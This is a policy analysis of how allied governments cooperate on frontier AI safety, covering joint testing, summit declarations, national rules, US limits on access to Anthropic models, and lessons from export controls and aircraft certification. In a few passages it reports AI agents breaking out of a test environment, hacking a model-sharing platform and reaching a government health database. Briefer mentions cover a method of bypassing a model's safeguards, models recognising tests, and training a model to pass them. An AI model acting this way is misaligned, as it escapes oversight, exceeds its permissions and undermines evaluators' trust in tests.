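In the pilot, experts from three countries closed most of a 6.5-point gap within weeks by reading each other's code. This gives some support to the idea that the "common technical understanding of AI safety risks" the Network's founders hoped for might lead governments' fears to converge. The support is limited because the experts were correcting a technical fault that nobody had a reason to defend.

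Joint testing did not, however, prevent a later split between the American government and its partners. The United States helped to found the Network and lead its first test, but later reportedly declined to back the second International AI Safety Report. The gap might have been wider without joint testing, and a test of school maths was unlikely to change a government's view of catastrophic risk. It would be more informative to ask officials how likely they think a particular danger is, before and after a joint test for it.

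Joint tests could also help allies cooperate without bringing their fears together. Take the three hypothetical allies from earlier. C refused the strict rule because it put the risk below the 4% at which the rule was worth its cost. Now suppose a joint test produces a warning that is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, each ally should multiply its odds by five:

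| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the test | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| After a warning that all three trust | 36% | 21% | 4.8% |
| After an equally strong reassuring result | 2.2% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

After the warning, the gap between A's and C's estimates grows from 9 percentage points to 31. The allies can cooperate despite the wider gap because C's estimate has passed 4%, which is enough for C to accept the strict rule.

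The warning can change C's decision only if C trusts the test. If C thought the warning only twice as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, its estimate of the danger would rise to 2% and it would still refuse. Common methods could give C the trust it needs, especially if its own institute helped run the test.

A reassuring test result would bring all three estimates below 4%, and the allies would then agree to do without the rule. But models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in ordinary use.

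## What allied governments have done on frontier AI rules and access

Since 2023 allied governments have signed a series of declarations on frontier AI, but few of these require much of them. The EU and South Korea have binding rules for developers of the most capable models, Japan and Britain rely mostly on cooperation, and the United States has a voluntary accord. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreigners from its two best models, which gave allies a reason to work together without waiting for Washington.

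### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Six months later, China did not sign the Seoul statement, which named specific dangers.

The table shows six governments' responses to the four summit texts and two later declarations.

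| | Bletchley, Nov 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, Feb 2025 | New Delhi, Feb 2026 | Finnish–Norwegian call, Sept 2026 | Paris, Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Britain | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed | Not at launch | Signed |
| France | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not at launch | Signed |
| Japan | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not at launch | Signed |
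| Canada | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| China | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The United States and Britain both refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, for nearly opposite reasons. The French hosts had moved the summit's focus from severe dangers towards open access, jobs and energy use. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Some critics suspected that Britain also wanted to please Washington, which its stated reasons don't rule out.

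A year later in New Delhi, both countries joined nearly 90 governments and international organisations in endorsing a voluntary declaration, mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still endorse the declaration because it did not create any global governance.

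These agreements are shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, because a government could sign all four without changing its policy. A refusal to sign is usually more informative than a signature because it strains diplomatic relations, but without an explanation it doesn't show what the government fears.

### The call from Finland and Norway

The leaders of Finland and Norway published a more demanding text on 21 September 2026, as heads of government gathered for the UN General Assembly. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists signatories from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Just over half the countries are European, and the others include Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries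 a day later. The text remained open to new signatories, and the number reportedly passed 30.

The signatories had recent events in mind when they wrote that AI systems had got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Two days after the call, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

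The call makes three requests:

- Companies should develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and help countries in every region to get scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

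The tests are "mandatory" only under the protocols that companies are asked to write for themselves. None of the governments promised to pass a law requiring the tests, so a Norwegian minister could endorse the call in full and still let a developer release an untested model in Norway.

The third request is the most ambitious. The signatories asked to explore the idea of an institution that would convene states once an agreed threshold was reached, though they did not propose a threshold. Such an institution would resemble Mengesha's if-then plans.

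The call does not name a rival, so signatories as different as Estonia, Kazakhstan and Turkey could all support it without agreeing about Russia or China. Such broad support is easier to get while the members are still exploring and not enforcing anything.

### The American response

In his General Assembly address the next day, President Trump rejected international oversight of AI and compared people who warn about AI with people who warned about global warming (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). He had earlier called the existential danger a "hoax". China did not support the call either.

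On 23 September, France, as president of the UN Security Council, chaired the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of advanced AI. France had argued that AI makes expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry more widely available, which would bring it within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes Kratsios's warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

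But the Center also describes an agreement that the United States did accept, a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. In October Trump rejected wider cooperation with China on AI safety, so he seems to have found a limited deal with a rival easier to accept than a general one with allies. This suggests that his administration objects mainly to shared institutions and binding rules. It probably saw some danger from AI, since otherwise it would have had little reason to discuss incidents with Beijing.

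### A declaration signed by companies

France held another meeting in Paris on 9 November. Nine governments and nine companies signed the resulting text, which the Élysée published as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments as Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Britain, France and Japan had not been among the first signatories of the September call, but the new declaration cites it as part of its groundwork.

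The September launch list and the November declaration together include eight of the Network's ten members, all but South Korea and the United States. Neither explains South Korea's absence, but South Korea's law is stricter than those of several signatories, so the absence doesn't show that its government is complacent.

The declaration gives the Network a role in making evaluation methods and results more comparable. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository that could hold test tools and results. They also promised secure channels for whistleblowers. The developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including models still in training or used only internally.

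Other promises are easier to avoid keeping. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practices. The signatories saw value only in exploring whether a cross-border mechanism for reporting incidents would help. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

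Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed although the US government did not, so American developers can evidently make safety promises to foreign governments without waiting for their own. Google and Meta did not sign, and a common standard that omits them would leave out a large part of frontier AI development.

### What developers have to do

Declarations matter less to a developer than the rules in the countries where it sells. These vary considerably.

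| | Which developers | Main duties or promises | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Those whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations in training | Evaluate models, reduce severe risks, prevent theft, report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| South Korea | Those whose models took at least 10²⁶ operations and meet other criteria | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, report to the science ministry | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for ignoring an order to comply |
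| Japan | All AI companies | Cooperate with government policy | None |
| Britain | Leading developers that agree to take part | Give the AI Security Institute access for tests before release | None |
| United States | Six companies that accepted the accord | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | None announced |

An operation here is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and governments count these steps as a rough measure of how capable a model may be. The EU's duties took effect in August 2025, and the AI Act's timetable gave the European Commission the power to fine developers a year later. The code of practice is a voluntary way to comply. A developer that signs it writes a safety framework and reports to the Commission's AI Office on each model with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way.

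South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, but the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 lets officials investigate harm and advise companies, and relies on companies' concern for their reputation. In Britain, developers voluntarily let the AI Security Institute test their models.

The American accord dates from 29 September 2026. On 9 October, Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, but the accord is voluntary, and it isn't clear what would happen to a company that didn't report one. On 3 December, Reuters reported that the White House had given the six companies until the end of the year to form the safety teams and hire the auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

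Suppose skipping a required test would let a developer release a model a month early and earn an extra €100 million. If the developer's yearly revenue is €20 billion, the largest European fine is €600 million. That fine would deter the developer if the chance of being caught and fined in full were above one in six. The largest South Korean fine would not deter it even if detection were certain. The developer might still comply to protect its reputation in South Korea or to avoid stricter rules later.

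Few of these rules had faced a real test by early December. The Commission had held its power to fine for only four months, South Korea was still in its grace period, and the American auditors' deadline had not arrived. Strict rules are therefore not yet proof that governments will enforce them strictly. The first time a government delays a popular model from an ally's leading company will be much better evidence.

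### One test for two governments

A developer can often use the same safety work in several countries. For example, an American company that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations might test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, record the method and results, and add safeguards. It could use this evidence in both its report to the EU's AI Office and its submission to the South Korean ministry, if the model also meets South Korea's other criteria.

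The company would still need two filings, because neither government has promised to accept the other's judgement. Even if the South Korean ministry found the safeguards adequate, the AI Office could still ask for more. The company's duties could also differ between the two jurisdictions, since a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is above the European threshold but below the South Korean one.

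Independent tests could also serve more than one government. The EU's code generally calls for developers to use qualified external evaluators for their riskiest models. A report from a British institute might help a developer meet that provision if the AI Office considered the testers qualified and the developer could share the findings. The Commission would still make its own decision about the model.

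American tests are harder for allies to rely on. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not published it in September. A foreign regulator can't compare its own requirements with a framework it hasn't seen. The minimum standards for American companies' internal controls may help if the government publishes them in enough detail.

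Incident reports may be the easiest documents to share. If thieves stole a model's weights, every government would want to know the date, the model and the likely consequences. The EU's code calls for a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Allies could agree on one form and let each government add questions. They would first need to align how they classify incidents, which the Paris signatories said they saw value in doing.

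Under the G7's Hiroshima process, developers voluntarily answer a common set of questions about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. Using one report for several governments saves work, but no government has to act on it, and a company's description of its own practices does not replace testing.

### Access to Claude Mythos

An institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer lets it, and the developers of the most capable models are mostly American. Early access also helps users. Anthropic's Claude Mythos models are very good at finding weaknesses in software, so a bank or ministry that gets one early can repair its systems before attackers get a similar tool.

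On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its most powerful public model, launched three days earlier. By several accounts, this was the first export control on specific AI models rather than on chips or other hardware (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not easily sort users of a shared online service by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

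Washington then restored access in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide | Nobody |
| By 27 June | The government allowed a limited release of Mythos 5 | More than 100 "trusted" American organisations |
| 1 July | News outlets reported that the government had lifted the controls on both models | Foreign as well as American users |
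| September | Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 | A set of American organisations |
| 11 October | A newspaper reported that American developers could again share models with Britain before release | Britain's AI Security Institute |

The reasons for the June order remain uncertain. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a method, published two days earlier, of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. The South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported a broader concern about military intelligence users in China, Russia and elsewhere. But *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department never explained its controls. Allies therefore had to guess whether they had lost access because of a safety problem, fear of a rival or a quarrel between the administration and the company.

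The order is strong evidence that the American government takes some AI dangers seriously, whatever Trump says in speeches, because it hurt a leading American company and its American customers. In June OpenAI also delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In both cases the government limited who could use a model, which is closer to a denial regime than to a common safety standard, and this time allies were among those denied access.

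The restrictions extended to testers in September, when Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute. This was the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Anthropic said it was working with the American government to extend access to more domestic and international partners.

Later that month the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give the institute new models until the American government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, cites an American official who said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official also said the request was made "because they're American companies".

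This is defensible on security grounds. Each extra tester of a model that can find serious flaws in thousands of programs is another possible source of leaks, and a government may reasonably want to protect its own networks first. But British banks use much of the same software as American ones and would stay exposed for longer. The delay also kept Britain from checking the model independently before its release.

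The policy did not last. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report that the administration had withdrawn its request. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately commented. In December, the British institute published results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so it had regained access to at least one model.

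These events fit Farrell and Newman's chokepoint effect. They also show that the effect can reach beyond its targets, since Anthropic's quickest way to exclude foreigners was to exclude Americans too. A company that expects such orders could build better nationality checks, and the next ban might then affect only foreigners.

### Cooperation among middle powers

Middle powers are countries with some influence but much less than the United States or China. Many of their governments were already uneasy before the June order. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) links their anxiety to rapid improvements in AI models, and argues from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger when they work together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly argues that none can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but together they can keep some real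 choice about technology.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened like-minded ministers on 18 September, three days before his prime minister signed the Finnish–Norwegian call. On 13 October Canada and Britain renewed a 2024 partnership between their AI institutes. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out plans to share information on frontier models and develop compatible security standards that would "enable recognition" of good practice. The two governments will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

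The plan to recognise common practices could lead to mutual recognition, but the partners have not yet promised mutual recognition. They agreed to develop compatible standards and to identify areas for later work on common standards.

The two governments announced the partnership soon after Britain had lost and reportedly regained early access, so it may have been a reply to the White House, but the timing doesn't prove this. The partnership already existed, and officials may have planned its renewal for months. Canada's September meeting came before the press reported the White House request, though after the June order and the release of Mythos 5.1. The incidents with OpenAI's agents gave both governments another reason to act.

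Britain and Canada are still working with the United States. They plan to pass sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Better cooperation with each other gives them a fallback if American cooperation weakens, and may also make them more useful to Washington.

Canada and France would still have trouble testing a model that an American company withheld from both of them. Each has a domestic developer, Cohere in Canada and Mistral AI in France, and both companies signed the Paris declaration. Sharing evaluations of their models would be useful practice, but it would reveal little about the dangers of a more capable American model.

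Middle powers might get more leverage from their markets. Suppose a required test would delay a model and cost the developer 3% of its yearly revenue. If Canada accounts for 2% of that revenue and is the only country to require the test, the developer does better by leaving Canada. If Canada, Britain and Japan together account for 12% and accept the same test, the developer does better by complying. Three different tests, each costing 3%, would cost 9% in total and make staying much less clearly worthwhile. Agreeing on a common method therefore gives these countries political leverage in addition to its scientific value.

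This strategy has risks. Washington could retaliate on behalf of its companies, or a developer could give its best models to American customers first. Consumers who lost access to a useful model might blame their own government. The EU is already testing part of this strategy by applying its rules to foreign developers that sell there.

Governments disagree about how much independence to seek. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help lead the middle powers. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* presents a strategy for Australia that accepts reliance on foreign models and tries to secure access to them. A country that follows this strategy has more reason to keep Washington satisfied and may hesitate to adopt a safety rule that American officials oppose.

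### Pax Silica

The United States offers allies a different kind of cooperation through Pax Silica, a group it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips, energy and other inputs AI depends on. Early members included Australia, Britain, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The EU reportedly joined in June 2026, after France had opposed the move.

At the group's second summit on 25 June, Jacob Helberg, the American under-secretary of state for economic growth, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he urged governments to see AI through "the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction. He criticised "digital sovereignty", the idea that a country should control every layer of its technology. He proposed "innovation sovereignty", meaning that a country should be able to contribute to future breakthroughs without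 recreating every existing technology at home.

The timing weakened Helberg's argument. When he spoke, the order barring foreigners from Anthropic's best models was thirteen days old and still in force, so allies had just seen how quickly they could lose access to the American technology he was advising them to rely on. His economic case may still be sound, since few countries could afford to build a whole AI industry alone, but it depends on allies trusting the United States to keep supplying them.

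Pax Silica is about who supplies the industry, and members can expect investment and more reliable supplies in return. The Finnish–Norwegian call is about how developers should test and control their models, which brings costs to the companies and benefits to everyone. By the reasoning of Olson and Zeckhauser's successors, the private benefits to members make Pax Silica easier to sustain than the call, even among governments that disagree about China.

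Australia and Singapore joined Pax Silica and later signed the call, so they evidently did not see the two as alternatives. They have not had to choose so far, because the call creates no binding rule that could delay an American product. They would face a harder choice if the United States made access to its models or chips conditional on lighter regulation. It could instead offer reliable access to allies that adopted strict common tests and protected the models from theft.

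## How far the lessons of export controls apply to AI safety standards

The history of export controls suggests that allies would struggle to sustain a shared AI safety regime. This argument is fairly convincing for rules meant to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals, because criminals can download models from developers outside the regime. It is less convincing for rules about how developers test and control their own most capable models. American and European regulators have long shared similar rules for aircraft, and kept them even after two crashes badly damaged European trust in American checks.

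### The pessimistic argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Allies disagreed about how dangerous the Soviet Union and China were.
2. Their disagreement weakened the controls they shared.
3. Allies would disagree in the same way about AI.
4. A shared AI safety regime would therefore weaken too.

The evidence for the first premise is strong. The second is mostly right, although trade caused some of the damage and COCOM lasted 44 years. The conclusion is quite modest, since a regime can be weak for decades without ending.

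The third premise is the most doubtful. Allies do disagree about AI, especially about loss of control, but the comparison holds only if this disagreement gives sceptical governments the same reason to stop cooperating that sceptics had in COCOM. Those governments gave up sales and in return got only protection from an enemy they did not much fear.

A Dutch minister who is not worried about China can still want the AI models used in Dutch hospitals to be tested. Safety rules also give some protection to a country that adopts them alone, so a safety regime can lose a member and still be useful to the rest. A Dutch ban on selling immersion lithography machines to China would have achieved little without a Japanese one, but Dutch users would still be somewhat safer if only the Netherlands required safeguards in the models sold there.

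A country's own AI safety standards can protect its people, but this is less of an incentive for a government that doubts the technology is dangerous. It sees little value in the protection, so it has much the same reason to refuse the burden as a government sceptical of COCOM's export controls had. Some dangers also cross borders. A Dutch rule would not protect the Netherlands from a model that escaped its developer's control in California.

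The targets of export controls have also worked hard to defeat them. Lind and Mastanduno report that the KGB had about a thousand agents assigned to steal foreign technology in the early 1980s, and that Chinese firms now get restricted chips through smugglers and shell companies. No foreign state has a comparable reason to defeat a British safety test, though a developer might train its model to pass one.

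The burden of AI safety rules falls on very few companies. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected that regulators could concentrate on five to ten of them. By comparison, each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield assumed that leading models would keep getting more expensive to train, and conceded that his proposals would be less persuasive if better algorithms made training cheaper.

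In COCOM, the most worried member, the United States, was also the most powerful, so it could press the others to go along. AI safety may be harder in this respect, because most frontier developers are American and Washington prefers voluntary promises, while many of the governments that want stronger tests have no frontier developer. Other allies can easily agree to strict rules because they have few developers to restrain, but for the same reason their agreement achieves little without Washington's.

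### Keeping the rules up to date

COCOM reviewed its lists every few years, which would be far too slow for AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years. At that average rate, it grows about ninetyfold in three years. A compute threshold that at first covered only the largest models would soon cover many ordinary ones. Better algorithms cause the opposite problem, because they let a developer reach a dangerous level of ability with less computing power and stay below the threshold.

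Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel should regularly revise the limits, using tests of how much models can do with a given amount of computing. They point out that the European Commission can already update the EU's threshold without full parliamentary approval. EU law gives the Commission that power, but independent allies would have to agree on every revision or trust a panel to decide for them.

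Frequent revisions also create more opportunities for a dispute. If each revision has a 90% chance of getting every member's consent, a regime that revises its rules twice in a decade has an 81% chance of completing both revisions. A regime that revises them twice a year has only a 12% chance of completing all twenty over the same period. A regime can survive a failed revision, but a consensus rule that was workable for COCOM might leave an AI regime unable to update its rules.

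### Chinese open-weight models

Export controls achieve little if the buyer can get an equivalent item from a supplier outside the regime. Officials call this foreign availability. For AI safety rules, the main example is Chinese open-weight models. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) argues that China is trying to gain influence through wide use of cheap models, not only by building the most powerful one.

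On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China released a joint report by their Republican chairmen on American companies' use of Chinese AI models. The investigators obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They concluded that companies choose Chinese models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American ones.

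According to company figures in IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one that was part of a larger system could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so spending figures are a poor measure of how much American business depends on Chinese AI.

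The chairmen announced their findings in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). They are not neutral, since they want a national effort to build American open-weight models, but the companies had no obvious reason to exaggerate their dependence on Chinese models.

These companies chose Chinese models when the United States had no binding federal safety rules for frontier developers, so the findings are not evidence that safety rules drive customers away. Price mattered more to them. Suppose an American model costs $10 for work that a Chinese model does for $3. A customer already willing to pay the extra $7 is unlikely to leave if a required test raises the American price by 2%, to $10.20.

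A long delay could do more harm. The committees report that in September 2026 an American developer tested a new open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, and found that it could write complete hacking tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. If an ally delayed an American model for six months, a Chinese model with similar hacking ability might become available first.

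Foreign availability weakens rules against misuse more than it weakens other safety rules. Suppose 100 criminals want AI to help them break into banks, 60 using American models and 40 using downloaded Chinese ones. New safeguards on the American models stop 50 of the 60. If 30 of those 50 switch to an equally good Chinese model, the safeguards have stopped only 20 of the 100 criminals.

The committees say anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also cite public reports that an attacker who breached several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. South Korea's AI law is one of the stricter ones, but it sets duties for developers, which do little to stop an attacker who already has the model.

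Foreign availability matters less for loss of control, as long as developers inside the regime build the most capable models. A test that keeps the most capable model from escaping is worth having even if nobody tests weaker models abroad. This argument weakens as Chinese models get closer to the frontier.

Governments can also regulate who uses a model. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the chairmen's twelve recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and testing them systematically. Such rules can influence a bank's choice of model but not a criminal's. Banning models for being Chinese would also revive the allies' old disagreement about China, while banning any model that failed a common test might not. Allies can share such tests fairly easily, since their institutes can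 download an open-weight model without asking the developer.

The supply of Chinese models may also shrink. *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) reports that Chinese regulators were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, even as President Xi Jinping promoted Chinese open-source models abroad. But China cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

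### Aircraft certification

Aircraft certification resembles an AI safety regime more closely than export controls do, because each government checks its own manufacturers' products. The United States and the EU rely heavily on each other's checks under an agreement signed in 2008 and in force since 2011. This is a form of mutual recognition, though neither side automatically accepts a whole new type of aircraft.

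Boeing applies first to the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which delegates much of the detailed checking to authorised Boeing employees. Boeing also applies to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which concentrates on new technology and on points where European rules differ, accepts the FAA's findings on most of the rest, and issues its own certificate. Airbus applies to EASA first and then to the FAA, which reviews its aircraft in the same way. For many parts and minor changes, one regulator accepts the other's approval without a second review.

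The American and European aviation regulators, the FAA and EASA, both approved the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software could repeatedly push the plane's nose down because of one faulty sensor. This contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. An international panel later found that the FAA had not known enough about the software to assess it independently. EASA had therefore relied partly on a check that the FAA had not properly made.

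The European aviation regulator, EASA, grounded the Boeing 737 MAX two days after its second crash, while its US counterpart, the FAA, still said it saw no reason to. The FAA followed a day later. EASA then insisted on approving Boeing's changes itself and carrying out its own wider review of the design. The FAA let the plane fly again in November 2020, and EASA did so ten weeks later with extra conditions, including a temporary ban on using the autopilot for certain high-precision landings. Boeing also agreed to work on making the plane less vulnerable to sensor failures, as EASA wanted.

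The agreement stayed in force, but the regulators now rely on each other less. They still accept many of each other's routine approvals, though EASA examines the safety-critical parts of American aircraft more closely, which takes longer. Even China, a rival that had grounded the plane before EASA did, helped address the problems by contributing experts to the international panel.

Mutual recognition would be harder for AI regulators than for aviation regulators. A plane crash is obvious and investigators can usually establish its cause, while experts still disagree about whether a serious loss of control over AI is likely. The United States and Europe also have roughly balanced interests in aviation. If Europe rejected Boeing's certificates without good reason, it would expect the United States to do the same to Airbus. Europe has no AI developer that matters as much to American customers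 as Airbus does, so the United States has less to gain from mutual recognition of AI tests.

The aviation case shows that a safety regime can survive a serious breakdown of trust, but aviation is one of the most successful areas of international regulation, and a less established regime might not survive. The case also suggests that a government that accepts an ally's AI tests should keep enough skilled staff to repeat the most important ones.

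### What comparative studies conclude

Researchers have drawn lessons for AI from many fields, and their conclusions depend partly on which cases they choose. Wasil and colleagues chose five security arrangements for dual-use technologies: the International Atomic Energy Agency, the START treaties, the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention. They examined each one's purpose, powers and governance, along with a case of suspected violation. They concluded that verification is essential, that requiring consensus can cause gridlock, and that countries are more likely to join if they get something in return, such as help with peaceful nuclear energy.

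None of the five arrangements is a product-safety regime like aircraft certification, and most of them bind rivals. Rivals expect each other to cheat, which helps explain why verification mattered so much. Allies might need less verification. All five arrangements also took effect, so they are a poor guide to why governments fail to reach agreement.

One of their examples, the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, does involve a split between allies. The United States withdrew in 2018 under the Trump administration, which thought the deal too weak, while Britain, France and Germany continued to support it. Iran kept complying at first, but less and less as American sanctions tightened. The remaining allies preserved the deal for a while but could not make up for the sanctions relief Iran had lost.

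Mengesha draws on nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and cybersecurity, which he chose because each carries a risk of catastrophe and needs many organisations to respond together. He found some useful tools, such as deadlines for reporting disease outbreaks and a standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents. Like his if-then plans, these don't require agreement on how likely a catastrophe is. But he warns that earlier regimes built trust over decades, and that AI harms often don't fit clear categories.

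The Wassenaar Arrangement can also support opposite lessons. Al Ramiah and colleagues present it as one of several examples of how governments can control dangerous technology, while Wasil and colleagues use it to illustrate gridlock. A better test of the pessimistic argument would compare safety regimes whose members disagreed strongly about a danger with regimes whose members mostly agreed.

### The dispute over a new COCOM

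In 2022, Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein proposed a formal successor to COCOM. They argued that the existing regimes cannot deal with China's ambitions because these regimes focus on weapons and Russia can block any change to most of them. They also feared that the allies' new cooperation on controls against Russia would fade unless governments made it permanent.

The proposed regime would begin with a statement of what the allies had already agreed to do about Russia. Members would then coordinate new controls, starting with exports to military users in countries under arms embargoes. In return, they would trade more freely with each other and be exempt from most American extraterritorial controls. Wolf made a similar case to a Senate committee in 2023, in *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed*. The Jamestown Foundation (2023) published another call for a new COCOM,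 arguing that American controls alone could not work when China was so deeply involved in the world economy.

Lind and Mastanduno think China's role in the economy is a reason not to attempt a formal regime, because it would make countries choose sides. If South Korea refused to join, Washington would probably punish South Korean firms and harm the alliance. Even in 1949 many of COCOM's founders hesitated to take sides, which is why it was so informal and secretive. Lind and Mastanduno also object to Wolf and Weinstein's wider aims, which included human rights and stronger supply chains.

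Events since then partly support both sides. Several allies adopted matching controls outside Wassenaar, as Wolf and Weinstein hoped, but without a new organisation. The MATCH Act has also caused the kind of quarrel that Lind and Mastanduno expected.

A safety regime could avoid Lind and Mastanduno's main objection by not naming a target. South Korea, for example, could then adopt common tests for its developers without choosing between Washington and Beijing. But their warning about wider aims still applies. If American officials used the regime to promote chip controls, or European officials used it to protect local AI companies, members would soon suspect that every safety proposal was really about trade.

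### Design options

The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) observed that the success of joint export controls depends partly on their membership, goals and mechanisms. Allies designing an AI safety regime could adjust all three to avoid repeating earlier failures.

| Option | Earlier failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Narrow scope | American officials tried to restrict even ordinary personal computers, and partners resisted |
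| Mutual recognition | Some exporters needed licences from two governments and suspected one of favouring its own firms |
| Tiers of membership | One member could block a change that all the others wanted |
| Thresholds agreed in advance | Governments argued about a sale when they already knew whose firm would lose |
| Consultation before departing from a partner's decision | Wassenaar members could undercut a partner's refusal and report it afterwards |
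| Compensation | Allies gave up sales because of a danger that others feared more |

A regime with a narrow scope would cover only frontier developers and a few severe dangers, such as biological weapons and loss of control, but it might not stay narrow. Lind and Mastanduno describe how American officials wanted wider export controls whenever civilian technology helped the Soviet army, a foreign crisis demanded a response, or politicians competed to look tough. But the main objection to a narrow scope is that it misses real dangers, such as thousands of criminals using a cheap model that falls below the regime's threshold.

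Mutual recognition would make it harder for one government to delay an ally's products. However, regulators that accept each other's approvals can also adopt each other's mistakes, as happened with the 737 MAX. Partners could limit this risk by repeating a sample of each other's tests, though each repeated test would reduce the work saved.

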